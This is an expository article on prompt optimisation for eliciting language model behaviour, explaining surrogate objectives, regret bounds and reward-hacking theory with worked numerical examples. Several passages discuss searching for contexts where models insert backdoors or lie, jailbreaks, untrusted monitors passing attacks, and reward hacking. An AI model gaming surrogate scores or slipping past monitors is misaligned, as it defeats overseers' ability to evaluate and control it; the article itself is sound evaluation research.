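# Eliciting model behaviour by prompt optimisation, and the gap between surrogate and true objectives

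## The elicitation problem and why its objective is replaced

Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for an input text that makes a language model produce a wanted kind of output. Developers use it to raise a model's accuracy on a task without retraining it. Safety researchers use it to find out what a model can do, or will do, under conditions that ordinary testing misses. In both cases, a person defines a score for outputs, and a program searches for the prompt with the highest average score. This average is very hard to optimise directly, so practical methods maximise a substitute that is easier to compute. The question is then how well a prompt that maximises the substitute scores on the original objective.

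### Utility and objective

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any sequence, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate a continuation, we draw a token from those probabilities, append it to the sequence, and repeat until we have added N tokens. A prompt z therefore determines a probability distribution over all continuations of N tokens, so for elicitation we can treat a language model as a function from prompts to distributions.

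Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, state the problem in these terms. The utility U is a function that assigns a number to each output, saying how far the output shows the behaviour or solves the task. The elicitation objective, or true objective, is

J(z) = E[U(Y)], with Y drawn from the model given z,

that is, the expected utility of the model's outputs when it receives prompt z. Given a set of allowed prompts, the elicitation problem is to find the member of the set with the highest J.

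In one of their test cases, the vocabulary has two tokens, an opening and a closing bracket, and each continuation is four tokens long. U is 1 if the brackets balance and 0 if they do not. Only two of the 16 possible continuations balance, (()) and ()(), so J(z) is the total probability of those two after the prompt z. If the model chose every bracket by a fair coin flip, J would be 2/16, or 0.125. J is a probability whenever U takes only the values 0 and 1. For a task with many questions, the prompt is usually an instruction placed before each question, and the expectation is taken over both the questions and the outputs.

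A hard prompt is made of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a user could type it. A soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors that the experimenter feeds to the model in place of token embeddings. Token embeddings are the lists of numbers into which the model first converts each token. Most soft prompts don't correspond to any text.

The choice of allowed prompts matters because a prompt can score well on J even though the experimenter learns almost nothing from it. If the aim is to make a model output a particular sentence, "Repeat after me" followed by the sentence will often do it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found that some of its automatic searches settled on this trick. Experimenters try to exclude such prompts by setting limits on length, fluency or distance from some original text.

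### Capabilities and bad contexts

Evaluators want high values of J for two different reasons. One is to learn how well a model can do a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts among several techniques for avoiding underestimates, along with tool access and picking the best of several answers. Underestimates do happen, since people have repeatedly drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release, according to *The Elicitation Game*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the EU's AI Code of Practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation, and gives prompt engineering as one example.

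In the notation above, a benchmark with one fixed prompt z₀ measures J(z₀) for each model, while the capability question is about the maximum of J over the allowed prompts. The two can rank models differently. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran six models on seven benchmarks under five prompting methods. Taking the best method for each model raised average accuracy by about 6 percentage points and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice reasoning test, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% under the standard prompt but trailed it by 78.4% to 80.6% under the best ones. Most of the gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which takes much less computation than a search. This raised the overall average from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the two prompt optimisers then brought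 it to 66.3%.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, measured the reshuffling with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Over eight datasets and five models, the mean tau between rankings before and after the instructions were optimised was 0.23. That is a weak correlation, but with five models, swapping two neighbours lowers tau by 0.2, and Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the optimisation runs to see how much of the movement was noise. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found the effect in newer models too, with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtaking two models that had started above it, Luna and Muse. Some optimisers in that study failed to validate any new prompt and returned the original.

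A failed search of that kind provides little information about the model. Properly measuring J for any prompt gives a lower bound on the maximum, and a failed search doesn't change that bound. This is an inconvenience for capability tests, but it is the main difficulty in the other use of elicitation, where the evaluator wants to conclude that the maximum is low.

That other use is the search for a context in which a model misbehaves. A model may act harmlessly in context A but, in a related context B, insert a backdoor into code, ignore a security bug or lie. The task is to produce B given A. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, call such texts "bad contexts" and stress that evaluators have to find them before deployment without knowing in advance which contexts cause trouble. The search also has uses beyond ordinary testing. Where a developer uses one untrusted model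 to monitor another, a bad context is an input on which the monitor lets an attack through. In training by debate, where two models argue opposite sides, it may be a counterargument that both sides have learned to avoid and that would change the winner.

Checking a candidate B is easy, since it only requires running the model on B and reading the output. The harder problem of extracting what a model represents internally may offer no independent way to confirm the result. Finding B is harder than checking it. The definition of a bad context is also awkward. Enough optimisation can push most models into most outputs, so a jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat safety training) counts as a bad context for a model that is otherwise well behaved. There is probably a sensible definition that excludes jailbreaks, but nobody has stated it precisely. Whether a prompt found by search reveals a behaviour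 or creates it is a separate question.

### Why direct search is hard

A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vᵐ prompts of length m. Baker and colleagues used a two-token vocabulary, which gives 2⁶ = 64 prompts of six tokens. They evaluated all 64, computing J exactly from the 16 continuations of each, so they knew the true optimum. At 50 tokens there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, prompts. Evaluating them all at a million per second would take about 36 years, so they could not determine the optimum.

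Real vocabularies are far larger. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small transformers with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. This allows 1.3 × 10²⁸ prompts of six tokens, which would take about 400 trillion years to go through at the same million per second, and about 10²³⁴ prompts of 50 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the fluent ones are still far too many to list, and we would also need to specify a rule that separates them from the rest.

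A search over a large space can succeed when it has a gradient to follow. Training a neural network is a search over billions of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the result changes when each number moves slightly. The program repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every number a little in the direction that helps. Tokens cannot be moved slightly, because there is nothing between "flower" and "password". Wu and Hilton use the gradient with respect to the token embeddings as a linear approximation to the effect of swapping one token for another, but the approximation holds only for small steps, and a swap is a large one. It also treats tokens one at a time. They give the example of a model whose score for the target is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same, which no ranking of single tokens can capture. In practice, as Graham and colleagues describe,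 the search gets stuck at a prompt that no single replacement improves, although changing several tokens together would.

Estimates of J are also noisy, because J is an average over everything the model might output and, outside toy cases, has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose the utility is 0 or 1 and two prompts have true J values of 0.50 and 0.55. With 100 outputs from each prompt, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the true difference of 0.05. Reducing the standard error to half the true difference takes roughly 800 outputs per prompt, and the search has to make many such comparisons.

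This is still an easy case, because both prompts produce the behaviour about half the time. For the behaviours that safety evaluators care about, U is zero on almost every output of almost every prompt. Suppose that a prompt elicits a behaviour with probability 1 in 10,000. The chance of seeing no instance in 100 sampled outputs is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 99.0%. An even chance of seeing at least one requires about 6,900 samples, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000. Until an instance appears, this prompt gets the same score as one that never produces the behaviour. Wu and Hilton point out more generally that when a probability is well below 1/n, the mean of n samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. An optimiser that starts where all the estimates are zero therefore gets no information about which direction to search.

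Probabilities this small occur in actual models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of the requests had at least one harmful answer when 10,000 were drawn for each. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because an automatic classifier decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests as having a harmful answer. Regardless of the exact percentages, a modest search that draws 10,000 outputs for each of 1,000 candidate prompts requires ten million outputs.

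A behaviour can also be rare because few prompts trigger it. Wu and Hilton had their models always output the most likely next token, so that each input either produced the target token or did not, and drew inputs at random from a fixed distribution. They chose targets that between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs would trigger. Their methods had a budget of 65,536 model calls, which gives random sampling about a 1 in 15,000 chance of finding even one trigger for the rarest targets. Gradient-guided search did better than random sampling, but it remains unreliable for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that it often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from the elicitation probabilities of a test set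 to the risk at deployment scale, and mentions optimisation as the natural alternative. Extrapolation forecasts how often a behaviour will occur but does not produce a prompt that triggers it.

### What search methods maximise instead

In practice, a search method maximises a surrogate objective, Ĵ, in place of the true objective, J. When both are on the same scale, the difference Ĵ − J at a given prompt is the surrogate gap. A search can still succeed despite a large gap, because success depends on the regret, the amount by which J at the returned prompt falls short of J at the best allowed prompt.

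The most common surrogate uses the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a given text. That probability is a product of one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum. Suppose a target answer has ten tokens, each with probability 0.1 after some prompt. The whole answer then has probability 10⁻¹⁰ and log-likelihood −23.0. If a different prompt raises each factor to 0.2, the probability becomes about 10⁻⁷ and the log-likelihood −16.1. A hundred samples from either prompt would almost certainly not include the answer, but the log-likelihood is clearly higher for the second prompt, and the model computes it exactly in one pass. Li and colleagues use it for what they call string elicitation, where the goal is one exact output.

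A tractable score can improve without serving its purpose. In one task, Graham and colleagues rewrite a sentence in a short story so that a chosen word becomes the more likely continuation. The surrogate is the difference between the model's raw scores for two words. For a story about a hiker who ends up either injured or triumphant, their search found "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", the kind of sentence the task was meant to produce. For a story about whether economists find a healthcare plan rash or sound, it returned a meaningless string about shingles, fever and headache, which raised the score for "rash" through the word's other meaning, the skin condition.

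The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. If P is a coin with a 90% chance of heads and Q is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.37, but swapping them gives 0.51. Li and colleagues subtract a KL term from their objective to keep the prompts close to ordinary text.

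A posterior is a set of probabilities after taking evidence into account. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time, and three tosses all come up heads, the posterior probability that it is the biased coin is 85%. The method of Baker and colleagues treats a prompt as evidence that shifts the probabilities of different hidden rules for continuing the text.

Five substitutions account for the methods examined in the following sections:

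- A target text replaces the utility, so that the search raises the probability of one fixed answer although many others might count as the behaviour.
- Continuous prompts replace hard prompts, which makes gradients usable and leaves the problem of converting the result back into text.
- Some methods put a simpler model in place of the language model, either a local approximation around the current prompt or a latent model of how the text is generated.
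- A sample of examples and outputs stands in for the whole population over which J is an average.
- A judge, meaning a model that scores outputs in place of a person or an exact check, supplies the utility.

Methods often make several of these replacements at once. Li and colleagues, for instance, elicit behaviours described by a rubric. They use a judge model to score outputs, and they score only one output per prompt, which the target model generates by choosing the most likely token at every step.

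## When maximising a surrogate also maximises the utility

Let z* be an allowed prompt with the highest J, and let ẑ be the prompt that the search returns. The regret is J(z*) − J(ẑ). Transfer means that a maximiser of the surrogate has small regret. Several conditions guarantee transfer, and some are much easier to satisfy or check than others.

### A bound from uniform accuracy

Suppose that Ĵ(z) is within ε of J(z) at every allowed prompt, and that the search returns a prompt whose Ĵ is within η of the highest value. We can write the regret as a sum of three differences:

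J(z*) − J(ẑ) = [J(z*) − Ĵ(z*)] + [Ĵ(z*) − Ĵ(ẑ)] + [Ĵ(ẑ) − J(ẑ)]

The outer brackets are each the surrogate's error at a single prompt, so neither exceeds ε. The middle bracket is at most η, because Ĵ(z*) cannot exceed the highest Ĵ. The regret is therefore at most 2ε + η, which is 0.12 when ε = 0.05 and η = 0.02. The factor of 2 is unavoidable without further assumptions. If two prompts have true utilities of 0.55 and 0.45 but the same surrogate score of 0.50, ε is 0.05 and the search may return the worse prompt, with a regret of 0.10, or 2ε.

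The proof uses the error at only two prompts, z* and ẑ. Writing g for the surrogate gap Ĵ − J, the same sum gives

regret ≤ g(ẑ) − g(z*) + η.

Errors at all the other prompts drop out. But the search picks ẑ for its high Ĵ, and since Ĵ = J + g, a prompt can have a high Ĵ because J is high or because the surrogate greatly overestimates it. The surrogate's average error on randomly chosen prompts is therefore a poor guide to g(ẑ), even when the errors are only sampling noise.

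### Surrogates that keep the order

If Ĵ = J + c for some constant c, the gap g equals c for every prompt, so g(ẑ) − g(z*) = 0. An exact search over Ĵ therefore returns a prompt that maximises J, even if c is large and Ĵ is a poor estimate of J. Wahi (2026) uses this case in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* to show that a numerically miscalibrated score can be harmless. The search also returns a best prompt when Ĵ is any other strictly increasing function of J.

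Scores with an arbitrary level are common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human comparisons between answers, then use it as the surrogate for training the language model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the standard statistical model, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. Because people in these datasets compare two answers to the same prompt, the data allow the level to vary from prompt to prompt. If a prompt search gives the reward model each candidate prompt along with the answer, the level c may differ between candidates, and then it no longer cancels when their scores are compared.

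The surrogate must also preserve the order of expected utilities, which is a stronger requirement than preserving the order of single outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) defines misspecification as a failure to preserve the true objective's preference order. For single outputs, U² preserves that order whenever U lies between 0 and 1. But suppose one prompt always produces an output with utility 0.5, while another produces utility 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. Their J values are 0.5 and 0.4, but their averages of U² are 0.25 and 0.4, so a search that maximises U² returns the wrong prompt. Only transformations of the form aU + b, with a positive, preserve the order of J for every possible set of prompts.

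*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies a weaker property, that raising the surrogate never lowers the true objective. The paper compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions or outputs, and each prompt gives one policy. A surrogate Ĵ and a true objective J are unhackable on a set of policies if no pair has Ĵ higher for one policy and J higher for the other, though ties are allowed. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1. A surrogate that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A surrogate that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the surrogate (1 against 0) but lower on the true objective (1 against 2).

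Maximising an unhackable surrogate can still leave regret. If the surrogate counts only the attic and the bedroom, cleaning those two rooms earns the highest possible score, so the search may stop there even though cleaning all three rooms would raise the true utility by 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary freely, an unhackable surrogate must rank all policies exactly as J does, unless the surrogate or J is constant. The argument is easiest to see when we can mix policies at random. Suppose that a surrogate Ĵ is unhackable and that neither it nor J is constant. Take a policy that is best on both scores and one that is worst on both, and follow the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Both scores rise steadily with λ. Any other policy ties with the mixture at some λ = α on J and at some λ = β on Ĵ. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between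 them would beat that policy on one score and lose to it on the other, which contradicts unhackability. So α = β for every policy, and the two scores rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend this to any set of policies that contains a small region within which the action probabilities can vary in every direction. The near-optimal policies include such a region, so the result holds even if we consider only them.

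Hard prompts of limited length form a finite set, and a different theorem applies to finite sets. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true objective and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable surrogate that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true objective does. They prove this by gradually changing the reward function until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The proof shows only that such a surrogate exists, so it gives no reason to expect that a particular judge or likelihood score is one. Neither theorem fits soft prompts well. Soft prompts vary continuously, but a few trained vectors have far fewer degrees of freedom than the set of all output distributions, and the theory for infinite sets of that kind is incomplete. Even when a surrogate is hackable, a reversal does no harm if the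 search never reaches the prompts involved.

Maximising the surrogate gives zero regret if the surrogate and the utility J have the same maximiser, even if they rank the other prompts differently. However, a slightly inexact search can still have large regret. Suppose three prompts have utilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, and surrogate scores of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.89. An exact search returns the first prompt and has no regret, but a search that stops 0.01 short of the maximum surrogate score may return the third, for a regret of 0.80. We also can't check directly that the maximisers match without knowing the best prompt, and if we knew it, we wouldn't need the surrogate.

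### Surrogates that never exceed the objective

If Ĵ(z) ≤ J(z) at every prompt, a high surrogate score guarantees a high J. For example, if the utility ranges from 0 to 1 and the search returns a prompt with Ĵ = 0.7, its J is at least 0.7, so the regret is at most 0.3. More generally, the regret is at most J(z*) − Ĵ(z*) + η, which depends only on how much the surrogate underestimates J at the best prompt, z*, and on the search's shortfall, η.

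In the bracket example of Baker and colleagues, the probability of the single output (()) is a surrogate of this kind, because the other balanced output, (), can only add to J. The search may still miss a prompt that reaches a high J by producing (). A surrogate that is zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, so the condition prevents false successes but not missed ones.

This suits an evaluator who wants to show that a model can do something. An evaluator who wants to show that no allowed prompt elicits a behaviour needs the reverse, a surrogate that never falls below J, together with proof that its maximum over all allowed prompts is low.

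### Calibrated surrogates

Statisticians have a well-developed theory of surrogates for classification, where a program predicts one of two labels. The program computes a number f(x) for each input x and predicts the label from its sign. The natural objective is the error rate, which is hard to minimise because it jumps when a prediction changes from one label to the other. Practical methods therefore minimise a smoother surrogate loss.

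Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, work out when this substitution is safe. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, at any input where one label is likelier than the other, requiring f(x) to have the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest expected loss one can achieve there. For every such loss they derive an increasing function ψ with

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

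where "excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any function f can reach. For the exponential loss, which is e^(−yf(x)) when the true label y is 1 or −1, ψ(θ) is 1 − √(1 − θ²). An expected loss within 0.005 of its minimum then guarantees an error rate within 0.1 of its minimum. As the excess loss goes to zero, so does the excess error.

This guarantee would be useful for prompt optimisation, but Bartlett and colleagues assume at this step that f can be essentially any function. It can then take the best value at each input without restricting its value at any other input. A prompt doesn't allow this because it is one text that affects the answers to all the questions at once.

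Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions, always giving the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. The surrogate is the average log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is calibrated on each question separately. Under prompt A, the correct answer has probability 0.55 on every question, so the model gets all ten right with an average log-likelihood of −0.60. Under prompt B, the correct answer has probability 0.99 on nine questions and 0.40 on the other, so the model gets nine right with an average of −0.10. If A and B are the only allowed prompts, the search returns B with a regret of 0.1, which more optimisation cannot reduce. The theorem still holds for both prompts, but its guarantee is weak because neither is close to the best surrogate value over all functions, where every correct answer would have a probability near 1.

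### Why correlation is not enough

People often defend a surrogate by reporting its correlation with the true score, but a high correlation does not guarantee that maximising the surrogate finds a good prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 allowed prompts. For 999 of them, the true score J is evenly spread between 0 and 0.8, and the surrogate Ĵ equals J. The last prompt has Ĵ = 0.95 but J = 0.05. Across all prompts, the correlation between Ĵ and J is 0.992 and the average error is 0.0009, yet an exact search on Ĵ returns that last prompt, with a regret of 0.75. The 2ε + η bound is too loose to help here, because ε is the largest error, 0.90.

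A weaker search does better. If we score 10 prompts chosen at random and keep the one with the highest surrogate score, its expected J is 0.72. With 30 prompts, expected J rises to 0.75. With 500 it drops to 0.42, because the sample has an even chance of including the misjudged prompt, and with all 1,000 it is 0.05. The expected surrogate score keeps rising as the sample grows.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a theory of reward hacking around this pattern. They start from a base policy (the behaviour before optimisation) and require only that the surrogate and the true reward correlate positively over the base policy's behaviour. In their definition, hacking occurs when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than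 that of Skalse and colleagues. Avoiding hacking in this sense is also a lower standard than achieving small regret, since a policy can beat the base policy and still be far from the best.

All five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested met the correlation condition, but unrestricted optimisation reduced the true reward in each. In a traffic simulation, for example, the surrogate was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commute time. The optimised vehicles blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

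They also prove a lower bound on the true gain. If we measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy and write r for the correlation, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [surrogate gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is 1 less than the average, under the new behaviour, of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its base probability. In the 1,000-prompt example, if the base policy picks a prompt at random, always returning one particular prompt makes that prompt 1,000 times as likely, so χ² is 999. The bound then allows J to fall as much as 0.351 below that of the average prompt, and the actual drop is 0.350. If we instead pick at random from the 100 prompts with the highest surrogate scores, χ² is only 9. The bound then guarantees an average J of at least 0.68, and the actual average is 0.75. A correlation measured before the search can therefore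 justify only a limited amount of selection.

It also matters which outputs we check the surrogate on. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that rarely produces bad outputs and a surrogate that overrates them. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is bad, that bad outputs are worth 1 less than good ones, and that the surrogate scores them 1 higher. Before optimisation, the surrogate's average error on the model's outputs is only 0.002, and a sample of 100 outputs contains no bad one about 90% of the time. If we then optimise by multiplying each output's probability by e^(10 × surrogate score) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, about 96% of the outputs are bad.

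Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the regret, after a penalty for moving away from the original model, by a product that includes the variance of the surrogate's error on the labelled outputs and a coverage factor, which is large when optimisation makes some outputs much more common than they were in the labelled sample. In this example the coverage factor is at least about 960 if the labels come from the original model. For prompt search, the corresponding precaution is to measure U at the prompts with the highest surrogate scores. Measuring U at the top-scoring prompt is enough to find the misjudged prompt among the 1,000, while measuring it at 100 random prompts misses that prompt 90% of the time.

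### Limits on distance from the starting behaviour

A search usually begins at some prompt z₀ whose outputs we can examine, and we might hope that a surrogate that works there also works for similar behaviour. Let e(y) be the scoring error on output y, which is the surrogate score minus U, and suppose that it always lies in an interval of width M. The gap at a prompt is the average of e over its outputs, so

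g(z) − g(z₀) = Σ e(y) · [p_z(y) − p₀(y)],

where p_z(y) and p₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the two prompts. Subtracting the midpoint of the interval from every e(y) leaves the sum unchanged, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The errors are then at most M/2 in size, so the sum is at most M/2 times the total of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Half of that total is the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no output in common. The gap can therefore grow by at most M × TV. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, TV is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the new output distribution from the starting one. This gives the form in which Wahi states the bound, M√(KL/2).

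The bound is loose for the changes that a search typically makes. If U and the surrogate score both run from 0 to 1, the errors can run from −1 to 1, so M is 2. The bound then allows the gap to grow by 0.2 at a KL of 0.02, and by 1 at a KL of 0.5. KL adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.005 per token reaches 0.5 after 100 tokens. When M is 2, the bound also can't establish that J has improved, because the surrogate can rise by at most TV and the bound allows the gap to grow by twice that. To establish an improvement, we need to know that the errors are smaller. If they never exceed 0.1 in either direction, M is 0.2 and a KL of 0.5 limits the gap's growth to 0.1, so a rise of 0.3 in the surrogate means that J has risen by at least 0.2.

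When the errors have no limit, a small KL may give no protection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider heavy-tailed scores, for which the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL. If the heavy tail comes from the errors rather than the utility, these policies may be no more useful than the starting model.

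Such a policy produces hugely overrated outputs, but only very rarely. Suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Raising that probability to 1/t increases the average error by about 2, and the KL is 0.036 when t is 100 but only 0.0008 when t is 10,000. If the error instead exceeds t with probability e^(−t), raising that probability to 1/t increases the average error by about 1. The KL is then 0.94 when t is 100 and 1.00 when t is 10,000, so a larger t does not reduce it.

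Kwa and colleagues prove that expected utility grows without bound as the KL penalty is relaxed, provided the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed utility. They doubt that the independence holds in practice. The two reward models they tested mostly appeared light-tailed. They also ran a gradient-guided token search for high-scoring text. The best text it found scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A bounded score, such as a judge's grade from 0 to 1, rules out the particular failure in which rare outputs raise the average score without limit.

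Even with bounded errors, we can't rank methods by how far they move. Wahi gives a counterexample with three outputs, x, y and z, all with a true value of 0. The surrogate score is 1 for y and 0 for the others, and the starting probabilities are equal. One method can stay at the start or move to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL of 0.280. Its largest possible gap is 0.33, which it has at the start. Another method can stay or move to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a KL of only 0.013, and its largest gap is 0.40. The shorter move goes towards the error and the longer one away from it. (The example concerns the gap alone, since regret is zero when every output has the same value.)

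Capping the number of edits to a prompt does not limit the change in the outputs, which is what the bound requires. Adding "Answer in French" is a three-word edit that changes nearly every output, which puts TV close to 1, while adding a page of background information may change almost nothing. Even with a cap on each step, the cumulative change can keep growing. We can estimate the KL from outputs sampled under the new prompt, but this requires their probabilities under both prompts, which developers of hosted models do not always provide.

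### Weights, selection and prompts compared

Wahi applies these results to three ways of optimising against a surrogate: training the model's weights, sampling n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n), and rewriting the prompt. If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, the first method's worst possible gap is at least as large as the second's. Whether a given training method can reproduce everything that prompts can do is an open question in each case, and a search over a larger set of behaviours may never find the worst one, so this result does not show that training is the most dangerous method.

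Best-of-n can only return outputs that the model already produces, and its KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.20 for n = 8. Limiting prompt length gives no comparable bound. If a developer runs best-of-n under an optimised prompt, the bound covers only the selection step, and we can't get the total divergence by adding the KL of the prompt change.

Wahi uses a calculation with five invented outputs to show that the effect of maximising a surrogate depends heavily on which outputs it scores wrongly. The calculation compares a surrogate that overrates rare, poor outputs with one that overrates the most common output, which is worthless.

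| Output | Starting probability | Utility | Surrogate that overrates rare outputs | Surrogate that overrates the commonest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

J starts at 0.31. With the surrogate that overrates rare outputs, best-of-n raises J to 0.68 at n = 8, but J falls to 0.29 by n = 100 and approaches 0.10 as selection concentrates on output e. Wahi represents weight training as a free reweighting of the outputs under a KL penalty. As the penalty weakens, J peaks at about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty. Prompts are represented by a family of distributions with one bounded parameter. Real prompts may not behave this way, but the family captures the idea that their reach is restricted. J ends at 0.60 because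 this family cannot concentrate on e.

With the surrogate that overrates the most common output, J falls from the start under both best-of-n and free reweighting. The restricted family does no better, with J dropping to 0.04 while its surrogate score reaches 0.87. Output a already has half the probability before optimisation, so even a restricted method can move most of the remaining probability onto it.

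## The likelihood of a target text as the surrogate

One way to avoid sampling is to choose a single output in advance. A person writes a target text y* that shows the behaviour, and the search looks for the prompt z that maximises log p(y* | z), where p(y* | z) is the probability that the model writes exactly this text after the prompt. For a target of T tokens, this log-likelihood is

log p(y* | z) = Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | z, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁).

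To compute the target's likelihood, the program runs the model once on the prompt followed by the whole target and records the probability of each target token given the tokens before it. This gives all T terms with no sampling error. The model sees the correct earlier tokens at every position, even where it would have chosen different ones. Because every token contributes to the score, a prompt that makes only the fifth token more likely scores higher, even if the model would almost never generate the first four on its own. The score also varies smoothly with the token embeddings, so backpropagation gives a gradient, which the token searches described later use.

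When likelihood is computed by supplying the correct earlier tokens, a prompt can give the target a higher likelihood and still fail to produce it under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Suppose one prompt gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.51. Greedy decoding then reproduces the target exactly, although its likelihood is only 0.0012. Another prompt gives nine of the tokens a probability of 0.99 but the first only 0.30, with 0.70 on a different token. The target's likelihood is then 0.27, over 200 times higher, but greedy decoding picks the wrong first token.

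### Successes that the target leaves out

Most behaviours can take many forms, and the target is only one of them. Let U be 1 for any output that shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and compare two prompts:

| Prompt | Probability of y* | Probability of other successful outputs | J | log p(y* given z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −2.30 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −4.61 |

The surrogate prefers A, although B succeeds five times as often. If these are the only allowed prompts, the regret is 0.48.

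We can split the score to see where the preference comes from. Let s(z) be the share of successful outputs that are y* itself. Then

log p(y* | z) = log J(z) + log s(z).

A search can therefore raise its score either by making success more likely or by making the chosen text a larger share of the successes. In the example, s is 83% for A and 1.7% for B. Moving from B to A lowers the first term by 1.61 and raises the second by 3.91. The surrogate ranks prompts exactly as J does when s is the same for all of them, for example when only one output counts as a success.

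Since y* is itself a success, p(y* | z) never exceeds J(z), so the target likelihood is a lower-bound surrogate of the kind described in the previous section. From the scores alone, we can conclude only that A succeeds at least 10% of the time and B at least 1%, even though B's true success rate is 60%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the target gets longer. If a prompt gives every token of a 100-token target a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000. p(y* | z) could be this low even if the model produces a close paraphrase of the target nearly every time.

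### Targeting only the opening words

A common way to deal with long targets is to target only the first few words of a successful output. The probability of an opening is the total probability of all outputs that begin with it, so an opening covers far more of the successes than one complete text does. But it also covers failures, because a model can write "Here is a proof:" and then give a wrong proof.

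When the target is only the opening of a successful output, its likelihood is no longer a lower bound on the true success rate, J. Suppose that all successes begin with the chosen opening. Prompt C produces the opening 90% of the time, and 10% of those outputs succeed, so J is 0.09. Prompt D produces it 30% of the time, and 80% of those outputs succeed, so J is 0.24. Selecting by the surrogate would favour C, whose score of 0.90 is ten times its true success rate.

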